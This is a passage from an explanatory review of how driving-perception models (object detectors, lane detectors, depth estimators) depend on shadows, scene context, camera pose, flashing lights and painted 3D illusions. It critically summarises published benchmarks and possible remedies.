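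If a road's brightness follows a bell curve, only about 0.13% of its pixels are darker than this threshold, so ordinary asphalt should rarely fall below it. Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues list eight later papers that used the same rule. They report that the rule worked in some settings, such as on highways and on overcast days, but had problems in cities and in sunshine.

One problem is that the rule defines what is too dark to be open road, not what is dark enough to be the underside of a car. Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues calculated the threshold for the cloudy and sunny scenes discussed earlier, and compared it with a threshold based on the shadows themselves:

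| | Cloudy road | Sunny road |
|---|---|---|
| Mean brightness of the open road | 105.9 | 170.9 |
| Standard deviation | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Threshold from the road (1998) | 60.0 | 124.7 |
| Threshold from the shadows (2017) | 34.9 | 45.6 |

On the sunny road, the 1998 rule accepted anything darker than about 125. That limit is far brighter than the area under a car, so the rule also marked shadows cast from the side. The bell curve also describes many roads poorly, because uneven light can make one stretch of good asphalt much darker than another.

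The 2017 method finds edges where brightness falls by at least half going up the image, and sets its threshold from the dark side of those edges. It then discards any dark strip whose width differs by more than 20% from that of a car at that row of the image, so it uses position and size as well as the shadow. In 13,726 daytime frames, it missed 14 of 12,418 vehicles in the lane ahead and drew the box wrongly around 246 others. About 7% of its candidates were false, often because a vehicle was crossing the road ahead. Ibarra-Arenado and colleagues planned to add a learned classifier to check each candidate. They could not compare these rates with those of the 1998 method because the 1998 report lacked details needed to reproduce that method.

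In daylight, then, the shadow is enough to find almost every nearby car, but that doesn't show that learned detectors need it.

### How much do other objects in the picture matter?

Researchers have studied the effect of surrounding objects on learned models more thoroughly than the effect of shadows. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) deleted one object at a time from photographs, filled the hole with generated background, and measured how the model's output changed for everything else in the image.

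In their experiment closest to driving, Shetty and colleagues used UperNet, a segmentation model that gives every pixel a label such as road, sidewalk or car. It was trained on ADE20k, a general collection of indoor and outdoor scenes. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true area of a class, and counted an image as affected if deleting an object changed this overlap by more than a set amount in either direction. Deleting cars affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. In one example, the model labelled part of the road as sidewalk after the car was deleted.

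The generated background could have caused some of these changes. Shetty and colleagues argue against this because each class was sensitive to only a few particular objects, whereas poor filling should have disturbed the output whichever object they deleted. Their argument is reasonable, but leftover shadows could still have contributed, because the deleted area was only slightly larger than the object.

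Unedited photographs avoid that problem. On 258 images with cars, UperNet's overlap score was 0.86 for road and 0.67 for sidewalk. On 149 images without cars, the scores were 0.68 and 0.40. Streets without cars may also differ in other ways, for example by being narrower or having less distinct kerbs. However, a second model, which Shetty and colleagues trained partly on images with objects deleted, scored higher on the images without cars, at 0.72 and 0.46, and about the same on images with cars. At least part of the gap therefore seems to come from UperNet's reliance on cars, and the rest may come from other differences between the streets.

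The researchers also tested image classifiers, which only predict whether an object is somewhere in the picture. The classifiers were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object. For each target object, the researchers compared an image with the target deleted to images that kept the target but lacked one other object. In 34% of cases, the classifier gave the image without the target a higher score for that target than at least one image that contained it. For computer mice this happened more than 90% of the time, even though the classifier's average precision for mice was high, at 0.88.

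*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) tested object detectors, which, unlike the two kinds of model above, draw boxes around objects. The researchers cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another at many positions, and ran detectors on each result. An elephant pasted into a living room went undetected in some positions, and in another the detector labelled it a chair. The detector also sometimes missed cups and books it had found before the elephant was added, even when the elephant didn't cover them.

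To measure how pasted objects affect detection of the original objects, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 images in 5-pixel steps. They matched the boxes before and after pasting and averaged their overlap, with a penalty for boxes that appeared or vanished. The score fell below 0.5 at 20.6% of positions, mostly because the pasted object hid something. When it covered none of the original detections, the share dropped to 4.5%.

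That remaining effect is real but has several possible causes. One is the hard outline that pasting leaves. Another is that detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes and delete any that overlap a more confident one, so losing one box can bring back another, which can lead to further changes. Unfamiliar combinations of objects can't fully explain the effect, because copying an object to another place in its own photograph caused similar errors.

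A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant to shadows. The detector YOLOv3 had labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the bounding box left the label unchanged, but also blanking the background inside the box corrected it to cat. Then filling the area outside the box with random noise changed the label to dog. The detector was therefore combining information from the cat, the background inside the box and the area outside it.

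A box around a car normally includes the dark gap between the tyres, so a detector can use the contact shadow. The example of one cat is not enough to tell how much weight a detector gives to such pixels, and the study's photographs were not chosen to represent traffic.

Some detectors rely most on the object itself. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes a test of a YOLOv9 model trained to find seals on ice, in which erasing the seal ended the detection in 36 of 44 images. This result may not carry over to driving, because a street offers far more hints that a car is present than ice does for a seal.

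### Training with and without shadows

The best evidence on car shadows and learned detectors comes from *MonoPlace3D* (Parihar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a study aimed at improving detectors that estimate three-dimensional boxes from a single image. The researchers inserted computer-generated cars into KITTI's training images, producing one edited image for each real one, and trained the MonoDLE detector on both the real and edited images.

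The researchers rendered each car's shadow separately under fixed lighting and copied it into the road scene, so they could train one version of the detector on inserted cars with shadows and another on inserted cars without them. The table gives average precision on real KITTI images, with the same 70% overlap requirement as in the camera-height tests. The three difficulty levels depend on how large and visible the cars are.

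| Cars added to the training images | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.45 | 13.66 | 11.69 |
| Without shadows | 21.45 | 14.21 | 11.73 |
| With shadows | 22.49 | 15.44 | 12.89 |

The shadows added 1.0 to 1.2 points at every difficulty level. This was only a fifth of the total improvement on easy cars, because the inserted cars helped a lot even without shadows, but it was almost all of the improvement on hard cars. When Parihar and colleagues required only 50% overlap, the shadows added 2.1 to 2.4 points.

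The differences are small, and the results don't include repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary by chance. The shadows helped in all six comparisons, but all six come from the same pair of trained detectors, so they are weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be.

If the effect is real, it could have at least two causes. MonoDLE may use the shadow to work out where a car stands, which would make cars without shadows poor training examples. Or a car without a shadow may be so obviously pasted in that the detector learns to recognise the pasting, which doesn't help on real photographs. Either cause would produce the same results, but researchers could separate them by testing both detectors on real cars with their shadows erased. If MonoDLE relies on shadows, its score should fall, but by less for the version trained on cars without them.

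Placing the added cars realistically mattered about as much as giving them shadows. Parihar and colleagues also placed the same kind of generated cars by a simple rule, anywhere on the road and facing the same way as the nearest real car. MonoDLE's scores were then 1.1 to 2.0 points lower than when a network that had learned where cars usually stand chose the positions. GUP Net, the detector that did badly when the camera height changed, scored 16.46 on moderate cars with no added cars, 14.56 with cars placed by the rule, and 17.28 with cars in the learned positions. It seems that detectors learn the usual layout of traffic from their training images, and that unusual layouts can interfere with this learning. The experiment doesn't show whether they would miss a real car standing in an unusual place.

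*3D Copy-Paste* (2023), an indoor study, suggests the same. It describes inserting objects into photographs of rooms at physically plausible positions, with matching light and shadows. This raised a 3D detector's average precision by 2.8 points, but the gain comes from position, lighting and shadows together, so it can't be credited to shadows alone.

### Flashing lights and darkness

A detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores boxes below a chosen threshold. A change in lighting can push a car's score below that threshold, so the car disappears from the output even though no part of it is hidden. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with the flashing lights of emergency vehicles. The study was prompted by 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles.

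In the main demonstration, the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 filmed a white Honda Civic carrying a red and blue light, which was off for 15 seconds and then on for 15. Feldman and colleagues ran four detectors on every frame: YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Confidence stayed above 0.9 while the light was off. When it was on, the confidence of YOLOv9, SSD and Faster R-CNN fluctuated, at times falling below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence was 0.98 with the light off and 0.03 with it on.

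In recordings of a blue light, the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell partly in time with the lamp. The confidence scores had a regular component at about 1.3 cycles per second, or one dip about every 0.8 seconds, and a light sensor pointed at the lamp measured the same frequency. Three tracking programs, which could have filled the gaps by linking detections from one frame to the next, did not make up for the lost detections.

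The size of the effect depended on the light. Across seven flash patterns from a blue light, Faster R-CNN still detected the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in about 90% of frames. With a red and blue light, its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames. A lower confidence threshold would keep more of these detections, but also more false ones.

The seven commercial driver-assistance systems that the paper says it assesses only supplied the cameras. They were the Tesla, a car from an unnamed manufacturer and five dashboard cameras with driver-assistance functions. All four detectors were public models trained on COCO. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector and say the crashes may have had different causes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.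 That reply supports the concern but not any particular explanation of the failures.

Feldman and colleagues attribute the effect to flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the colours of the car in the image. This is plausible, but their test of flare removal gives it little support. On YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.63 before flare removal and between 0.44 and 0.59 after it, depending on which of four existing methods was used. YOLOv3's average was 0.50 before and between 0.30 and 0.51 after. Either flare is not the whole cause, or these methods damage the image as much as they repair it.

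Retraining the detectors helped more. Feldman and colleagues added artificial flashes to about 27,500 night images and retrained the detectors on a set containing them, which raised Faster R-CNN's average confidence from 0.63 to 0.80. Adding their own flare-removal network raised it to 0.81. For YOLOv3, average confidence was 0.54 with retraining alone and 0.71 with both. These figures measure only confidence, not whether the retrained detectors also reported more false obstacles.

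Flashing lights change the appearance of the car itself, so they don't test what happens when shadows are removed. Another part of the study bears on shadows indirectly. The researchers filmed a grey Ford Fiesta from 5 metres away in ten videos, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded to darkness. They did this once with the emergency light on and once with it off. With the light on, confidence became less stable as it got darker. Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence in any frame was 0.95 in the brightest video and 0.59 in the darkest. With the light off, all four detectors stayed highly confident even in the dark.

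By then the light meter read 0 lux, so the car's contact shadow must have been very faint unless a nearby lamp cast one. This suggests that detectors trained on varied photographs can recognise a car without a dark patch beneath it. But this was only one car, and its shape is easy to make out at 5 metres. A shadow could still matter for a car 50 metres away that covers a few dozen pixels.

### Shadows on traffic signs

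A shadow can also fall on the object that a model has to identify. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, showed that simulated shadows on pictures of traffic signs could make a network misidentify the signs. The shadows caused errors on 98.23% of the test images in a US dataset and 90.47% in a German one. A search program had placed them to cause errors, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the shadow of a tree or a lamp post would do so. The network also only had to name the sign in a picture, whereas a detector first has to establish that something is there.

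## Can a shadow or a painted pattern be mistaken for something real?

A network that relies on dark lower edges can miss an obstacle that has none, or detect an object where there is only a pattern. MonoDepth detected plain black rectangles as obstacles, although only their darkness and outline suggested an object. On real roads, shadows, tar repairs, reflections and the occasional picture painted to look three-dimensional might have a similar effect. Researchers have tested shadows mostly on lane-detection software, and deceptive pictures mostly on depth models.

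### Shadows that resemble lane lines

A lane detector is a network that finds lane markings in a camera image so that a driver-assistance system can keep the car between them. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present LanEvil++, a test of such networks. They built 94 scenes in the CARLA simulator and took 90,292 images from them: 40,000 ordinary training images and 50,292 test images of scenes with and without misleading patterns. The 14 kinds of pattern, each shown at five levels of severity, fall into four groups: road damage, traffic that hides the markings, reflections and shadows.

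The shadows come from street lights, fences, rails and overhead wires. Street lights and fences cast long, thin shadows on the road when the sun is low. By the formula given earlier, an 8-metre lamp post casts a 30-metre shadow when the sun is at 15 degrees. Light passing through the gaps in rails forms bright lines on the road that resemble lane markings in both colour and shape. A detector can also mistake the dark shadow of a wire, or the lighter strip between two such shadows, for a marking.

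Real wire shadows may be less deceptive than this suggests. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so the edge of a shadow blurs by about 1 centimetre for every metre between the object and the road. A fence right beside the lane casts crisp lines, but a wire 2 centimetres thick and 8 metres up leaves only a faint streak. A simulator that gave wire shadows hard edges would exaggerate the problem.

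Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on the ordinary images and compared their scores on matching scenes with and without each pattern. They also tested four vision-language driving models, which answer written questions about short video clips. The table shows the average loss in percentage points, calculated from each model's results.

| Pattern | Lane detectors, accuracy | Lane detectors, F1 | Vision-language models, answer score |
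|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 7.20 | 12.80 | 0.56 |
| Reflections | 6.95 | 13.39 | 2.85 |
| Traffic | 2.96 | 7.20 | 3.26 |
| Road damage | 2.59 | 3.92 | 1.16 |
| Overall | 5.27 | 10.49 | 2.03 |

Accuracy is the share of points on the real markings that the detector places within 20 pixels of their true position. F1 is based on whole lines and combines the share of reported lines that are real with the share of real lines that the detector finds. A line counts as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct. If a line drops from 90% of its points correct to 80%, accuracy on that line falls by 10 percentage points, but the whole line counts as missed in F1. This helps explain why the F1 losses are about twice as large.

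Shadows reduced accuracy the most, but reflections reduced F1 slightly more than shadows did. The 7.20-point loss is an average, and one detector, GANet, lost 9.58 points. The ranking also depends on how strong the researchers made each pattern, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a shadow with that of a crack.

The averages also depend on the mix of severities. The mildest patterns reduced accuracy by 2.51 points and the most severe by 19.07, while the overall loss was 5.27. If all five levels counted equally, the middle three would have to average a loss of only about 1.6 points, less than the mildest level. The most severe images must therefore make up a small part of the test, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when a strong shadow falls along the lane.

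### Hidden lines and invented lines

A lane detector can mistake a shadow for a line, or it can miss or misplace a real line because a shadow makes it harder to see. The accuracy score covers only the second kind of error, because it counts only points on real markings. A detector could find every marking, also report a fence's shadow as a line, and still score 100%. The loss of 7.20 points therefore means that detectors missed or misplaced real markings. False lines may have caused some of these errors by drawing detectors away from the real markings, but the score doesn't measure how often this happened.

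F1 falls both when a detector reports a line that isn't there and when it misses a real one, so the F1 figures mix the two errors. Separate figures for false and missed lines would show how often detectors mistake the shadows for markings.

The shadows were also new to these detectors, because the training images contained none of the designed patterns. A detector trained on real roads would have seen many shadows. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, tested a detector trained on TuSimple, a dataset of real highway scenes, on 1,400 photographs from the researchers' own drives that showed the 14 kinds of pattern. Its accuracy was lower than on normal frames by 13.55 points for shadows, 12.84 for reflections, 8.61 for traffic and 7.48 for road damage.

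So training on real images did not make this detector immune to shadows. The size of the loss is less certain, because the researchers chose the photographs for how clearly they showed the patterns and took the normal frames from other moments on the drives. Traffic, weather and light may have differed as well as the shadows, whereas in the simulator the rest of the scene stays the same.

The vision-language models seem to cope much better with shadows, but their scores measure more than how well they detect lanes. ChatGPT graded how closely each answer matched an expected answer, and the questions also covered the weather, other road users and sensible driving decisions. A model can therefore misread a line and still give a mostly correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also write that they fine-tuned these models on LanEvil++, although the benchmark provides only test clips for them. If the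 models were trained on clips similar to the test clips, the drop in their scores would understate the effect of shadows.

### When the software steers the car

A wrongly detected line matters only if it affects the driving, so Zhang and colleagues let two systems drive a simulated car through eight of their scenes, two from each group of patterns, with five runs per scene. They counted a failure when the car moved more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds.

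One system was OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that people use in real cars. The paper reports that road damage caused such a deviation in 92.31% of frames, and that the car hit a wall in a scene with tyre marks. It gives no separate OpenPilot result for shadows.

The other system, LMDrive, which uses a vision-language model to drive, failed in 77.5% of cases with misleading patterns and 11.25% of cases without them. These figures again combine all four groups. In one scene with the shadow of a rail, the car ran into the side of the road. Shadows had barely affected the written answers of the four other vision-language models, so a high answer score is weak evidence that a model would steer safely past a shadow.

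The 2024 study also tested Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo stops when it meets a lane line, so the researchers counted stops instead of swerves. The car stopped in six of eight tests. This resembles the effect of a false obstacle, since the car brakes for something flat. But the paper doesn't report how often the car stopped on the same roads without the patterns, so it doesn't show how many of the stops the patterns caused.

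Zhang and colleagues also tested a real car with its assistance system on, and it steered noticeably off course when driven through a shadow. They could not name the car because of a confidentiality agreement, and they don't report how many trials they ran. The test shows that the problem can occur outside a simulator, but not how often.

In the 2026 study, small robot vehicles drove around a model road with and without added patterns, which were shadows from adjustable lamps and patches that imitated road damage. A two-wheeled robot with a lane detector finished 32 of 40 runs without the patterns and 9 of 40 with them. A four-wheeled robot with a vision-language model finished 23 without them and 4 with them. These results combine both kinds of pattern. When the researchers examined the two-wheeled robot's failures, they found that shadows and reflections had partly hidden the real edges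 of the lane, so the detector misjudged the lane's centre.

### What do lane errors show about obstacles?

Lane markings and shadows are both flat patches that are brighter or darker than the road around them. A lane detector that mistakes a shadow for a marking is only confusing two kinds of flat mark, whereas a model that reports a shadow as an obstacle would be mistaking a flat mark for a solid object. LanEvil++ doesn't test for the second error, and Zhang and colleagues leave three-dimensional object detection to future work.

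Lane errors can still affect how a car responds to obstacles, because a driving system uses the lane to decide which objects are in its path. If a shadow moves the estimated edge of the lane by a metre, the system may treat a car parked beside the road as in its path and brake, or treat a stopped car ahead as in the next lane and fail to brake, even if it has located both cars correctly.

The depth-model tests described earlier, on MUAD's streets and Nugent and colleagues' indoor objects, don't settle whether ordinary shadows on a road cause false obstacles. The LanEvil++ scenes could provide a more direct test, because researchers can edit them and the simulator provides the true distance at every pixel. Researchers could run a depth model on the same road with and without a fence's shadow, and check whether the model places the shaded road nearer than it is.

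### Paintings of holes and objects

Researchers have tested depth models much more directly on pictures that artists paint to look three-dimensional. An early example, *Stereo Anywhere* (2024), introduced 26 scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, or like transparent surfaces with something behind them. A laser measured the true distances.

*The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) describes a larger collection, with 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that suggest depth on a flat or gently curved surface. About 80% of the scenes are outdoors and 40% are on pedestrian walkways. The researchers outlined each deceptive area by hand, leaving out any real people or objects on it. They took four random crops from each photograph, which gave 1,872 pairs of a full image and a crop. The deceptive area fills at least 40% of every crop, but much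 of the surrounding scene is gone.

Nobody measured the true distances in these photographs, so the scores use the one thing the researchers know about the painted area, which is that it is nearly flat. Take three neighbouring values a, b and c in a depth map. If they rise or fall evenly, then

a − 2b + c = 0

The values 5, 6 and 7 give zero, while 5, 6 and 5 give −2. Nguyen and colleagues rescale the depths in the painted area to a common range, then compute this bend across the area, ignoring its sign. They then calculate two scores.

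The Deviation Composite Score (DCS) measures how much false relief the model adds. For each pair, the researchers add up the largest tenth of the bends in the full image (F) and in the crop (C). With a bar for the average over all pairs, the score is

DCS = √(F̄² + C̄²) + average of √(F² + C²)

The two terms are usually close to each other. Both grow when the model adds relief to either image.

The Confusion Composite Score (CCS) measures how much the prediction changes when the surroundings disappear. It uses the average bend in the full image (f) and in the crop (c), leaving out the smallest tenth of the values:

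CCS = (|f̄ − c̄| + average of |f − c|) / √2

If the crop adds relief to some pictures and removes it from others, the differences cancel out in the first term but not in the second. A model that predicts the same bends in both images scores zero, even if it predicts a deep hole in each.

Nguyen and colleagues tested 17 versions of current depth models. These are some of the results, where lower is better:

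| Model | DCS | CCS × 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | 495 | 6.0 |
| Depth Pro | 649 | 16.0 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 995 | 14.7 |
| Depth Anything V2 for outdoor distances, large | 1,085 | 39.2 |
| Depth Anything V2 for outdoor distances, base | 1,439 | 58.0 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 101.3 |

A DCS has no unit, so interpreting these numbers requires a comparison. The researchers used an image generator to replace the painting in four of the scenes with a plain surface while keeping the surroundings as similar as possible. The score was about 861 for the originals and 54 for the edited versions. Adding random noise to the edited images raised their score to at most 65, so slight image degradation doesn't explain the gap.

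The comparison has only four scenes and 16 crops. Besides removing the illusion, the edit removed the painting's colours and sharp edges, leaving a plain surface, so the model may have been reacting partly to the edges. A fairer control would replace the painting with an equally detailed flat pattern that doesn't suggest depth, such as the same picture cut into pieces and shuffled. If that also scored around 54, it would show that the false relief comes from the depicted scene.

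### What the bend score misses

The older Depth Anything has about half the DCS of its successor, V2, but it isn't necessarily harder to fool. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the depth maps and found that when both models produce a false shape, V2's has sharper edges. The depth surface bends more at sharper edges, which raises the DCS, so a blurry false hole gets a better score than a crisp one.

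Some of the outdoor models predict a single distance for the whole painted area, as if an upright board stood on the road. This may be the most dangerous error for a car, because the patch looks like an obstacle directly ahead. But the patch is nearly flat inside, so it adds little to the DCS. The large outdoor model scores better than the base version partly because it produces smooth patches like this, even though they don't match the real surface.

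The type of depth map also matters. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flat surface stays flat in a map of disparities. This is not true of a map of distances. With KITTI's camera, points on a level road 60, 80 and 100 pixels below the horizon are 19.83, 14.87 and 11.90 metres away. Their bend is 19.83 − 2 × 14.87 + 11.90 = 1.99, even though the road is flat. A model that outputs distances could therefore score worse than one that outputs disparities, even if both are right, unless the researchers convert the maps first.

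These problems make the ranking of models uncertain. They don't cast much doubt on the basic finding, because published depth maps from several quite different kinds of model show false holes and bumps.

### Why does a crop fool a model that read the full scene correctly?

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, Depth Anything V2 correctly shows a painted stretch of road as flat when given an image of the whole street, but shows an obstacle when given only the painted part. Across the Depth Anything models, the false bends in the depth maps were usually stronger for cropped images than for full ones.

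The full image contains kerbs, pavements and a horizon, which together indicate that the road surface continues under the painting. The crop removes many of these cues and leaves the ones inside the painting. Artists paint holes using converging lines, shading and shadows, which also indicate depth in a real scene. The outdoor models sometimes ignored a painting when pavements or a road horizon were still visible in the crop, which supports this explanation.

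No model could always meet the standard Nguyen and colleagues argue for, which is that a reliable model should report the same flat surface however much of the scene is visible. If a painting reproduces exactly the light that a real hole would send to the camera, a tight crop of the painting is identical to a photograph of the hole. A model that always answered "flat" would miss the real hole. The failure on crops is therefore partly a limit of single images. A mistake on the full photograph is stronger evidence of a weakness in the model, because the model has more information to use.

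Part of the difference may also come from the cropping. Depth models usually enlarge a small image before processing it, so they can produce finer detail in the crop than in the same area of the full photograph. This effect seems small on plain surfaces, since the edited scenes had a CCS of only 1.4 in the table's units, compared with 7.4 for the originals. It could be larger on a detailed painting.

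A car's camera normally sees the whole street, so most of these crops are harder to interpret than ordinary driving images. But a large vehicle can hide the kerb and horizon, and a painting close to the car can fill much of the view.

### When does a second camera help?

A second camera can resolve many of these illusions because how far a painted point shifts between the two views depends on the distance to the painted surface, not the distance depicted. Suppose a painting on the road 10 metres ahead depicts something 15 metres away. With the camera spacing and focal length from the earlier stereo example, a real object at 15 metres would shift by 25 pixels, while the paint shifts by 38. This difference is easy to measure, but it shrinks with distance. If the painting is 50 metres away and depicts something at 55 metres, the shifts differ by only 0.7 pixels.

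Yao and colleagues tested this with almost 3,000 scenes of paintings on walls and floors, printed pictures, videos on screens, holograms and mirrors. Most of the images are for training and come from web videos and video generators. The test set has 617 real frames from 72 scenes, recorded with a stereo camera and a laser-based depth camera, and contains only paintings, pictures and screens. They used an existing dataset, Booster, for glass and other transparent objects.

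The table gives the share of pixels where the disparity was wrong by more than 5 pixels.

| Model | Input | Flat pictures and screens | Transparent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 30.6% | 50.9% |
| Depth Pro, rescaled to the true distances | One image | 24.7% | 40.4% |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 36.6% | 50.2% |
| VGGT | Several views | 37.2% | 55.8% |
| RAFT-Stereo | Two views, matched point by point | 3.0% | 47.5% |

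RAFT-Stereo rarely made large errors on flat pictures. It relies on the shift between the two images, so the depicted scene has little influence. DUSt3R and VGGT also receive more than one view but did about as badly as the single-image models. Yao and colleagues conclude that these two still rely heavily on what they learned about single images. A second camera therefore helps only if the model uses the shift between the views.

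The matching method also fails on transparent objects. Both cameras capture the objects behind a pane of glass, so the software matches points on those objects and calculates their distance instead of the pane's. Mirrors cause a similar error because the reflected scene shifts between the two images as if it were behind the mirror. Wet roads might do the same, although Yao and colleagues did not test them.

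The large advantage on flat pictures needs two caveats. Yao and colleagues write that they fine-tuned models on their illusion images before the test, but Nguyen and colleagues, who reprint the scores, mark RAFT-Stereo as not fine-tuned. If it was fine-tuned, the comparison with the single-image models is less fair. The test scenes are also mostly tabletops and indoor walls, where the shifts are large. The geometry should be the same on a road, but the test doesn't measure how well the method works at 50 metres.

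The same reasoning suggests that stereo matching would locate an ordinary shadow on the road surface, because the shadow's edges shift exactly as the asphalt does, but none of these papers tests that. Yao and colleagues show pictures of a 3D object detector, YOLO3D, making errors on their illusions, but they don't report how often it erred.

### Ordinary shadows and deliberate illusions

A deceptive painting is designed to combine several consistent depth cues, while a lamp post's shadow is only a dark shape with edges, and the post itself is usually visible nearby. A model that is fooled by a carefully painted hole might therefore have no trouble with the shadow. Nguyen and colleagues state that cast shadows are outside the scope of their benchmark, so its results can't show that a depth model would mistake a shadow for an obstacle.

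Many street paintings also look three-dimensional from only one viewpoint. As a car approaches, the picture stretches and the illusion fades. A moving camera captures some of the same information as a pair of cameras, and people in Gibson's experiment likewise stopped seeing the illusion when they moved their heads. The single-image depth models in these tests were each given only a still picture, so a system that compares successive frames could do better.

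Shadows are far more common on roads than deceptive pictures. They appear on almost any sunny street, and Zhang and colleagues note that official crash records in the United States and Britain list them among the factors that contribute to accidents, though mostly accidents involving human drivers. Elaborate paintings of holes are rare in traffic lanes. Large advertisements are a more ordinary kind of deceptive picture, but they make up only 8% of the collection by Nguyen and colleagues. The collection can't be used to estimate how often a car would encounter an illusion, because the researchers searched for photographs that contained one.

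Because shadows are so common, even a very low error rate could matter. If a lamp post casts a shadow on the road every 40 metres and a system wrongly brakes for one shadow in 10,000, it will brake without reason about once every 400 kilometres. Drivers report sudden braking near shadows, but a test with a few hundred images would be far too small to detect such a low error rate.

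## Where does the reliance come from, and what reduces it?

A network might come to rely on shadows or on an object's position because its training images are too alike, because the loss function rewards any cue that helps predict distance, or because its architecture picks up some cues more easily than others. All of these could be true at once. To separate their effects, researchers have to change one and keep the others fixed.

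### Do uniform training images cause it?

Training the same network twice, on images that differ only in one regularity, tests whether the reliance comes from that regularity. Kumar and colleagues ran this test for camera height. GUP Net did well at the new heights only when they had trained it on images taken from those heights, so its main problem was unfamiliar views.

In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for camera roll. They estimated the tilt of 20,000 photographs from a large general collection and found that most were nearly level. They then rotated the images in five test datasets, including KITTI. All four existing depth models they tried did worse on the rotated images. Depth Anything V2's average relative error rose from 0.096 on upright images to 0.127 on images rotated randomly by up to 90 degrees.

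A network trained on 200,000 unaltered photographs had an error of 0.135 on rotated test images. Retraining it with random rotation and cropping reduced the error to 0.119. The architecture and the loss stayed the same, so the level training images probably explain part of the weakness on rotated images, although the cropping may have helped too.

Errors grew as the images were rotated up to about 60 degrees, but shrank again near 90. Tang and colleagues suggest that the networks have seen a few sideways images, because some photographs taken with the camera on its side never get turned upright. Image size may also contribute, since a rotated image is largest at 45 degrees and the network shrinks large images more, which loses detail. But when the researchers cropped the images to keep the resolution constant, the errors still grew with the angle.

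The results for camera height and roll make it plausible that KITTI's uniform shadows caused MonoDepth's reliance on dark edges, but the experiments described here don't show it directly. Van Dijk and de Croon tested only networks trained on ordinary images. Parihar and colleagues trained detectors on inserted cars with and without shadows, but tested them on real KITTI images, where nearly every car has a shadow. The equivalent experiment for shadows would be to train one copy of MonoDepth on ordinary KITTI images and another on the same images with the shadows under many of the cars erased, then give both the fridge test.

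### Does the loss reward the wrong cue?

A network whose training loss depends only on its final distance estimates may learn to rely on whichever cue is most often available. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Excavating the Potential Capacity of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, conjecture that networks depend on vertical position because almost every training image contains that cue, while other cues appear in fewer.

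The best evidence on this comes from *CHARM3R*. Kumar and colleagues combined GUP Net's direct depth estimate with the one from the position formula. In one version they fixed the weights so that both estimates counted equally, and in another the network learned the weights during training. These are the average precision scores at 70% overlap:

| Version of GUP Net | 0.70 m lower | Training height | 0.76 m higher |
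|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate only | 9.46 | 53.82 | 7.23 |
| Position formula only | 0.98 | 26.61 | 5.39 |
| Both, learned weights | 8.25 | 56.49 | 9.53 |
| Both, equal weights | 19.45 | 55.68 | 27.33 |

With learned weights, the detector scored best at the training height but lost almost all the benefit at other heights. The direct estimate is much better than the position formula at the training height, so the loss did little to reward using the formula's estimate, even though it would have helped on another vehicle.

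This result depends on the data as much as on the loss. If the training images had been taken with the camera at several heights, the same loss would have penalised a detector that ignored camera height. A cleaner test of the loss would keep the images fixed and add a penalty for relying on the cue, for example when removing a car's shadow changes the car's estimated distance.

### Does the architecture matter?

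The comparison of MonoDepth with DPT can't be used to isolate the effect of architecture, because the two networks also had different training data. Other studies have trained several architectures on the same images. Kumar and colleagues tested two detectors, GUP Net and DEVIANT, each with two different backbones (the part of a network that extracts features from the image). All four combinations scored between 49 and 54 with the camera at its training height and between 4 and 8 with it raised. But all four were convolutional, so a transformer might behave differently.

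Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on the same simulated images. Shadows lowered their accuracy by between 4.95 and 9.58 points. The two detectors with transformer components, LaneFormer and CLRNet, lost 7.21 and 6.27 points, near the middle of that range. Architecture therefore seems to affect how much accuracy a detector loses, but none of these designs avoided the loss.

### Averaging two estimates

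As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose a version of GUP Net that weights its two estimates equally, so that their opposite errors partly cancel. They report an improvement of more than 45% at unseen camera heights. The strict score improved more, doubling with the camera lowered and nearly quadrupling with it raised. But these gains closed only 16% and 37%, respectively, of the gap to detectors trained at those heights.

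The effect on accuracy at the training height varied. GUP Net's strict score rose slightly, but its score at 50% overlap fell from 76.47 to 74.47, and from 73.49 to 67.83 with a smaller backbone.

Averaging the two estimates doesn't remove the reliance on familiar positions. Both are still wrong at a new camera height, and the method works because their errors happen to be similar in size. Another detector or lens could produce errors that cancel less well. All the tests at several heights used simulated images. The detector also needs the correct camera height, which a car manufacturer would know.

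### Training on hard examples

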